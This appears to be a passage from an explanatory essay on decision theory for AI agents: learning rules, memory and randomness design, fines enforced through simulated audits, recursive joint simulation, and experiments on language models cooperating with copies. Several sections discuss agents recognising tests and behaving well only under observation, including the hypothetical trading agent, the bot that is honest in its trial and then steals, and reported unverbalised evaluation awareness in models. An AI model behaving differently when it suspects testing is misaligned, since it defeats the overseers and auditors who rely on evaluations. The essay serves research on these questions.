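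Driverless cars may face the first situation. Suppose a maker randomly picks each day whether to test careful or aggressive driving. Other drivers can't tell which style is being tested, so careful driving looks good. But once people know that this type of car is always careful, they may start cutting in front of it.

The learner's policy may also never settle. In the Death in Damascus problem, the agent chooses between two cities and survives only if Death, who predicts its policy, goes to the other one. The best policy is to toss a fair coin. A learner that almost always takes the action with the highest estimate can't do that, so it keeps switching. A softmax learner, which chooses at random but favours actions with higher estimates, can do better. In a version where the best policy is to choose one city two thirds of the time, Bell and colleagues found that a softmax learner reliably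 learned that policy if they reduced its randomness slowly enough.

A policy-gradient learner can adjust its action probabilities directly, without estimating values, by making each action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed. When the learner has copies, what it learns depends on whose actions the update credits. In the dilemma used in *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a forum post about the language model Kimi, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives its copy 2. If the update credits only the player's own action, cooperating looks worse by 1, and the learner drifts towards defecting. If it also credits the copy's action, which comes from the same policy, cooperating gains 2 − 1 = 1. Kimi moved towards causal decision theory, which is what crediting only the player's own action would produce.

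Learners that assign values to whole policies avoid the problem. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such learners converge to the policy EDT would choose from the ones they consider. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites the failures of value-based learners as a reason to evaluate policies more directly. Its agent, built for small Newcomb-like problems, plans for the worst case among several models of its environment.

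The source of the reward can matter too. Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent that maximises a score from an overseer, who calculates the score as an expected utility. The agent and the overseer each use a decision theory, and which one the agent's behaviour reflects depends on the situation.

### Learning with limited memory

Bell and colleagues leave imperfect memory and policy-gradient learners for later research, but the absentminded driver problem is simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose the driver makes many trips with the usual payoffs and continues with probability *p*.

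One value-based method waits until the end of each trip and records the payoff once for every action taken. The agent leaves at the first exit with probability 1 − *p* and at the second with probability *p*(1 − *p*), so the average payoff recorded for leaving is 4*p*/(1 + *p*). The average for continuing is (4 − 2*p*)/(1 + *p*). These match the values that CDT with GT gave earlier, because a trip with two visits adds two records. The averages are equal only at *p* = 2/3, which is the best policy.

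This result no longer holds if the learner makes a small change and records each action at most once per trip, which is also a standard method. Continuing twice on the way to the motel then adds one record instead of two. The average for continuing becomes 4 − 3*p*, and the two actions have equal averages when *p* is about 0.76.

Q-learning and Sarsa, two widely used value-based methods, make a more serious error. After each action, rather than at the end of the trip, they update that action's estimate using the immediate reward plus the current estimate for the next situation. A driver who continues past the first exit reaches the second, but has only one set of estimates for both.

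The driver keeps mixing only if leaving and continuing have the same estimate, *Q*. Continuing from the first exit leads to a situation that the learner values at *Q*, and continuing from the second pays 1. The average of these can equal *Q* only if *Q* is 1. The estimate for leaving is still 4*p*/(1 + *p*), so the two estimates are equal when *p* = 1/3. That policy is worth only 1, the same as always continuing. Under it, continuing is actually worth 2.5, but the learner estimates it at 1. The theorem from Bell and colleagues doesn't apply, because the estimates never become accurate.

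A policy-gradient learner that uses the payoff of the whole trip doesn't have this problem. After each trip, it multiplies the payoff by 1/*p* for every "continue" and by −1/(1 − *p*) for every "leave", and adds up the results. Trips home and to the motel contribute, on average,

4*p*(1 − *p*) × (1/*p* − 1/(1 − *p*)) + *p*² × 2/*p* = 4 − 6*p*.

This is the slope of the ex ante expected utility, so the learner moves towards 2/3.

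| Learner | Chance of continuing at balance | Worth in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, using whole trips | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Average payoff, recording every action | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Average payoff, recording each action once per trip | 0.76 | 1.31 |
| Q-learning or Sarsa | 0.33 | 1.00 |

A value-based learner may not stay at its balance point. If it always takes the action with the higher estimate, it will swing between leaving and continuing. The policy-gradient learner can stay at the balance point because it stores the probability itself. But it only follows the slope, so in Three Awakenings it would usually learn "always Right" if it started at 0.9.

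## Designing agents that forget, are copied or are tested in simulation

Before computing a policy or training an agent to find one, a designer has to decide what the agent will record, which inputs it will treat as the same situation and where its randomness will come from. These choices determine the decision tree, so they can matter as much as the choice between CDT and EDT. If someone else tests the agent in simulation, their choices also affect the tree.

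### What the agent records

Conitzer notes that economists have paid little attention to games with forgetting, partly because they can't make human players forget a specific fact. An AI designer can choose anything from a system that forgets everything immediately to one that instantly shares all its data about every user. Privacy is one reason to make a system forget, as with the forgetful car. A system that works for several people may erase its memory before it starts to represent someone new. Conitzer suggests that one could then think of it as several agents.

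Designers also use forgetting to make large games manageable. According to *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, forgetting has been crucial to the best poker programs. The full game is too large to represent, so the programs solve a simplified version in which players forget less important details. Suppose a program distinguishes 1,000 situations in each of three rounds. By the end, it may need a separate entry for each of a billion sequences if it remembers every round, but only 1,000 entries if it remembers just the current one. A program that remembers just the current round isn't absentminded as long as it knows which round it is in, so GT and GDH give it the same credences.

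The same paper measures how much forgetting reduces an agent's payoff. The value of recall is the agent's payoff if it remembers everything it once knew, divided by its payoff if it forgets. An absentminded driver who remembered passing the first exit would get home every time, for a payoff of 4 instead of 4/3, so the value of recall is 3. In a more extreme example, Lenny has to choose left *n*/2 times and then right *n*/2 times, and his memory resets after each choice. He can do no better than toss a fair coin each time, which succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ. With ten choices, that is 1 in 1,024, but he would always succeed if he remembered his choices.

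Memory can also be valuable without absentmindedness. Dory sees one of *n* equally likely signals and has to name it twice, but forgets it after the first answer. Her second answer is a guess, so she succeeds with probability 1/*n*. If a single agent's decision tree has neither absentmindedness nor chance events, memory doesn't raise the value of the best policy, because the agent can fix every action in advance.

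The paper bounds how much an agent can lose through absentmindedness by using the probability that an agent without memory takes the actions along a given path. To get home, the driver must continue once and then leave, and flipping a fair coin for each choice produces that sequence with probability 1/4. Memory can therefore multiply the driver's best expected payoff by at most four, for any non-negative payoffs on that road.

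A very small record may be enough. Suppose handing back the wheel gains 6 if the driver is careful and loses 2 at each of two emergencies if the driver is careless. Without memory, the car's best policy is always to hand it back, which is worth ½ × 6 − ½ × 4 = 1. If the car stores one bit recording whether there has already been an emergency, it can hand back the wheel the first time and keep it the second, which is worth ½ × 6 − ½ × 2 = 2. The designer can weigh this gain against the driver's interest in having no record. In larger trees, choosing the best use of limited extra memory is NP-hard, even for someone who can look up the best policy for each option.

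Extra memory can also introduce bad ratifiable policies. Suppose that in a decision tree, going left twice is worth 1, going right and then left is worth 0.01, and anything else is worth nothing. If the agent forgets its first choice, its only ratifiable policy is to go left twice. If it remembers, it can also settle on going right and then left, while planning to go right at the second choice if it went left at the first. This foolish plan makes going left at the start look worthless. The usual test doesn't rule out the plan, because the agent never reaches the situation where it would carry it out.

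Stricter versions of the test fix this by considering nearby policies that give every action a small positive probability. Lambert and colleagues introduced the version for CDT, and the value-of-recall paper adds one for EDT. With perfect recall, only optimal policies pass either version. But if the agent gains only some of its missing memory, even the stricter EDT test can admit a worse policy than before, so a designer who adds memory should recompute the policy.

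### Which inputs count as the same

An agent that uses EDT with GDH needs to define "the same situation" identically for its beliefs and its decisions. Suppose the car's belief module reduces each emergency to a few standard fields, so that all emergencies look alike, but its decision module treats every camera image as a separate situation. The car's credence in a careful driver is then 1/2, and it considers only the present emergency when it chooses. Neither module accounts for a careless driver's other emergency, so the car makes the same mistake as CDT with halving.

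If the belief module uses the full images and the decision module uses the standard fields, the car counts the other emergency twice, as EDT with GT does. If both modules use the full images, the car makes neither mistake. The GDH credence falls to about 1/3 and the car considers one emergency at a time, so it behaves much like CDT with GT.

However, treating every image as different gives up an advantage of EDT. If Beauty's room in Three Awakenings had unique wallpaper each day and an EDT agent treated each pattern as a separate situation, the agent would consider changing only one press at a time, and "always Right" would be ratifiable again.

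Serial numbers have the same effect on a program that runs on many devices. If each copy takes its own number into account, no two copies are in the same information set, so an EDT agent that links its choice only to choices made in identical situations treats the other copies' choices as fixed. A designer who wants the copies to choose together should keep the number out of the decision module.

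The designer also has to decide whose interests each copy serves. Conitzer notes that self-driving cars of the same make may share data and software updates, so they are in some ways a single system. But an owner may expect their own car to protect their safety and keep their location private. The boundaries between agents can also differ by purpose, since cars could share all their data but make selfish decisions, or make altruistic decisions but share little data.

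### Randomness and the choice of policy

Erasing an agent's memory can accidentally remove its ability to randomise independently. Suppose the designer restores the absentminded driver's software from the same saved copy before each exit, including the state of its random number generator. The generator then produces the same number at both exits, which is equivalent to tossing a coin once, in the bar. If the driver continues with probability 2/3, the expected payoff falls to 2/3.

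Copies that start with the same random seed have a similar problem. If the content recommendation system from the first section used one seed on every phone, all the phones would make the same choice, which would defeat the purpose of randomising. The designer can prevent both failures by drawing random numbers from a source outside the saved program, such as electrical noise in the device.

An agent that randomises correctly can still settle on a bad ratifiable policy, as Three Awakenings showed. It is therefore safest to compute a good policy in advance, install it, and have the agent calculate its credences assuming it follows that policy.

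In some trees, a ratifiable policy is guaranteed at least a fixed fraction of the best value. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* calls a tree smooth if, for some reference policy and fixed numbers λ and μ, every policy meets the following condition. If the policy is worth *v*, and its information sets are switched one at a time to the reference policy, the resulting payoffs average at least λ × (best value) − μ*v*. When the original policy is ratifiable under EDT with GDH, none of these switches gives a payoff above *v*, so the average is at most *v*. It follows that *v* is at least λ/(1 + μ) times the best value.

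### Fining a trading agent in simulation

Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine a trading tactic that benefits the agent using it but harms the market. An authority such as the US Securities and Exchange Commission has trouble detecting the tactic in real trading, but it can run copies of the agent in a simulated exchange and charge a fine in real money if a copy uses the tactic. An agent that can't tell which exchange it is in may decide the tactic isn't worth the risk.

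How large must the fine be? Suppose the tactic earns 10 in the real market. The real run always takes place, and with probability 1/2 the authority adds two simulated runs, with a fine of *f* each time the agent uses the tactic in one. In advance, a policy of using the tactic is worth

10 − ½ × 2*f* = 10 − *f*,

so a fine above 10 makes it unprofitable.

Under GT, the agent expects one real run and one simulated run on average, so its credence in each kind is 1/2. A halfer gives credence 1/2 to there being no test and divides the other half equally among the three runs that occur if there is one. Its credence is therefore 2/3 that it is in the real market and 1/3 that it is in a simulation.

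| Pairing | Value of using the tactic | Fine that deters it |
|---|---|---|
| CDT with GT | ½ × 10 − ½*f* | Above 10 |
| EDT with GDH | ½ × 10 + ½ × (10 − 2*f*) | Above 10 |
| CDT with halving | ⅔ × 10 − ⅓*f* | Above 20 |
| EDT with GT | ¼ × 10 + ¾ × (10 − 2*f*) | Above 6.67 |

A fine of 15 deters agents with either matched pairing, but not an agent using CDT with halving, which keeps harming the market and costs its owner an average of 5 per real run. With a fine of 8, an agent using EDT with GT avoids the tactic even though it is profitable on average. An authority that tests this way needs to know an agent's pairing to predict which fine will deter it.

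The authority can avoid this difficulty by adding exactly one simulated run every time. This requires the same number of simulations on average, but every course of events now contains two runs, so all four pairings have a threshold of 10. Rare, large audits make the difficulty worse. If the authority adds ten simulated runs with probability 1/10, a matched agent still needs a fine above 10, but an agent using CDT with halving has a credence of only 1/11 that it is in a simulation, so it needs a fine above 100.

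### Tests the agent can recognise

These calculations assume that the agent can't distinguish a test from real trading. Suppose the authority always adds one simulated run, but the agent recognises it 90% of the time and then avoids the tactic. It never mistakes the real market for a simulation. Evaluated in advance, using the tactic whenever the market seems real is worth 10 − 0.1*f*, so deterring even a matched agent takes a fine above 100. The pairing matters again because the number of runs that seem real now varies, and deterring an agent that uses CDT with halving takes a fine above 190.

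Language models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that this evaluation awareness occurs at significant rates and that the models don't always express it in words. A tester who reads only a model's stated reasoning could therefore overestimate how convincing the simulation is.

Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer argue in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) that convincing simulations of AI agents are possible, at least in principle. A program receives information about its environment only as a stream of bits, and a simulator can supply the same stream. They expect this to become much harder in practice the more contact the agent has with the real world.

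For example, Alice and Bob each want to donate to an organisation, but only if the other does too. They could each give a trusted third party, Cecile, a program that takes a list of numbers and returns a donation amount. If Cecile's computer is secure, neither program can tell whether its answer will move real money. But if the programs had to log in to Alice's and Bob's bank accounts, Cecile would have to build convincing copies of the banks' systems.

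### Simulation and trust

The possibility of being simulated can also give an agent a reason to cooperate. In the trust game, player 1 can give $10 to player 2. The money is tripled, so player 2 receives $30 and can return any part of it. A selfish player 2 would return nothing, so player 1 gives nothing. Conitzer and Oesterheld suppose that the players are programs and that player 1 can simulate player 2 before deciding. When player 2 sees the $30, it may be in the simulation, where returning money would lead player 1 to make the real investment.

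They leave open how such a game would play out, but we can work through a simple case. Suppose player 2 knows that player 1 will run one simulation and will invest only if the simulated player returns *x* dollars. If player 2 returns *x* with probability *r*, and otherwise nothing, it can expect

*r*(30 − *xr*).

This is highest at *r* = 1 as long as *x* is at most 15, so player 1 can demand half the money and rely on getting it. Both matched pairings support this policy. With EDT and GT, player 2 would return $15 only 73% of the time.

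Player 1 can demand more by running *k* simulations and investing only if player 2 returns the money in all of them. The most player 1 can demand is then 30*k*/(*k* + 1) dollars, which is $20 for two simulations and $27 for nine. But with two or more simulations, "always keep the money" becomes ratifiable under CDT, because if player 2 expects to keep the money in the other simulations, returning it in one will not lead player 1 to invest.

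Forgetting can create trust in much the same way. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* describes Alice, who is considering an investment bot called Bobble that offers a free trial. If Bobble cheats during the trial, Alice leaves. If it behaves honestly, she hands over her money, which Bobble can then invest or steal. Suppose Bobble gets 2 for investing honestly, 3 for stealing, and nothing if it cheats in the trial. If it can't remember whether the trial is over and behaves honestly with probability *c* each time, its expected payoff is

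2*c*² + 3*c*(1 − *c*) = 3*c* − *c*².

This is highest at *c* = 1, so Bobble is always honest and Alice can trust it. If Bobble could remember the trial, it would behave honestly during it and steal the money afterwards. Alice would foresee this and refuse to deal with it, so Bobble's better memory would leave both worse off. Forgetting no longer keeps Bobble honest if stealing pays more than twice as much as honest investment.

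### Recursive joint simulation

In the trust game, only one player runs simulations, but Kovarik and colleagues study a device that shows both players a simulation of their own interaction before they choose. Running it once doesn't help the players cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Players who see a simulation know that they are real, so they have no reason to cooperate, whatever happened in the simulation.

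The proposed device is recursive. The simulated players also watch a simulation, whose players watch another, and so on. Each time the device is due to start a simulation, there is a small chance, say 1%, that it won't, which prevents an infinite chain. The players in the deepest simulation choose first, without seeing a simulation. Each pair above them sees all the earlier choices before making its own, and only the real players' choices determine the payoffs.

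Kovarik and colleagues prove that this game is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game. If the device starts another simulation with probability *p* each time, and the deepest simulation counts as round 1, then round *t* is the real one with probability *p*^(*t* − 1) × (1 − *p*). Round *t* has the same weight in the repeated game if players discount each later round by a factor *p*, so any pair of strategies gives the same expected payoffs in both games.

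Consider the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, in which mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4. Suppose both players cooperate unless they see a defection in an earlier round, in which case they defect. A player who sees only cooperation has credence 1 − *p* in being real and *p* in being simulated. If real, the player gains 1 by defecting. If simulated, defecting leads the real players to defect, which costs 2. Cooperation is the better choice if

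2*p* ≥ 1 − *p*,

that is, if *p* is at least 1/3. With a 1% chance of refusal, *p* is 0.99 and the condition holds easily.

This reasoning works under both GT and GDH. When players choose, they can see how many simulations lie below them. Only one round has that number, so they aren't absentminded, even though they don't know how many simulations lie above them. If they also had to agree to each new simulation before seeing any results, they would be absentminded when making that decision.

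The equivalence also has drawbacks, because a repeated game has many equilibria, including mutual defection and some very unfair ones. For example, one player could threaten to defect unless the other accepts being exploited whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten. Kovarik and colleagues expect such outcomes to be rare, because players probably have to agree to use the device and would agree only if they expected to gain.

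A fixed limit on the number of simulations also undermines cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Players who see the maximum number know that they are real, so they defect. Players who see one fewer know that their choice can't prevent that defection, so they defect too, and the same reasoning continues down to the deepest simulation.

### What language models do

Many copies of the same language model may already interact, so their decision theories have practical consequences. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma and told each one how similar it was to its opponent, from 0% to 100%. The researchers collected ten answers from each model at each similarity level. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time.

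With a similarity score, six of the nine models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. They were versions of Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek, Kimi, Gemma and Qwen. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, often treating its opponent as a separate decision-maker, as CDT recommends. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of its answers, but stopped cooperating at higher levels. GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection throughout.

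The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated mainly out of self-interest. They often treated the score as the probability that the opponent would make the same choice, but they also had to assume what it would do otherwise. With the payoffs used above, cooperation is worthwhile at scores above 1/3 if a dissimilar opponent always defects, and above 2/3 if it always does the opposite.

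Kundu and colleagues also propose an equilibrium concept in which a player who changes strategy expects the opponent to make the same change with probability *b*. It gives the usual Nash equilibrium when *b* is 0 and the behaviour of exact copies under EDT when *b* is 1. In the example here, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium when *b* is at least 1/3, the same threshold as for *p* in recursive joint simulation.

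Other results are harder to reconcile with a stable decision theory. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when the researchers told them only that the similarity score was unavailable. Gemini and Claude responded to scores that were random noise. Some models also cooperated less when the prompt described differences from the opponent instead of similarities.

Researchers have also asked models about decision problems directly. Oesterheld and colleagues found in 2025 that more capable models tended to favour EDT, and Anthropic found the same trend in 2026 when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7. This trend doesn't show that capable models follow EDT in particular, because functional decision theory gives the same answers to almost all the questions, as people who worked on the test explain in comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a forum post about the evaluation. In one run, Opus 4.7 departed from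 EDT on eight questions, and functional and updateless decision theory agreed with EDT on six of them. According to the post, the model says no when asked directly whether it endorses EDT.

These tests measure how models choose or which arguments they accept, but not whether they assign self-locating credences by GT or GDH. Measuring evaluation awareness comes closer, but a model using either rule might suspect it is being tested.

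The trading agent could serve as a more direct test. Suppose a model knows there is a 50% chance that it will be run twice in simulation as well as once for real. If it uses the tactic when the fine is 15, it gives the simulations too little weight, and if it avoids the tactic when the fine is 8, it gives them too much. If it uses the tactic at 8 but not at 15, it behaves like an agent with a matched pairing. A Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy could then help show whether that pairing is CDT with GT or EDT with GDH.
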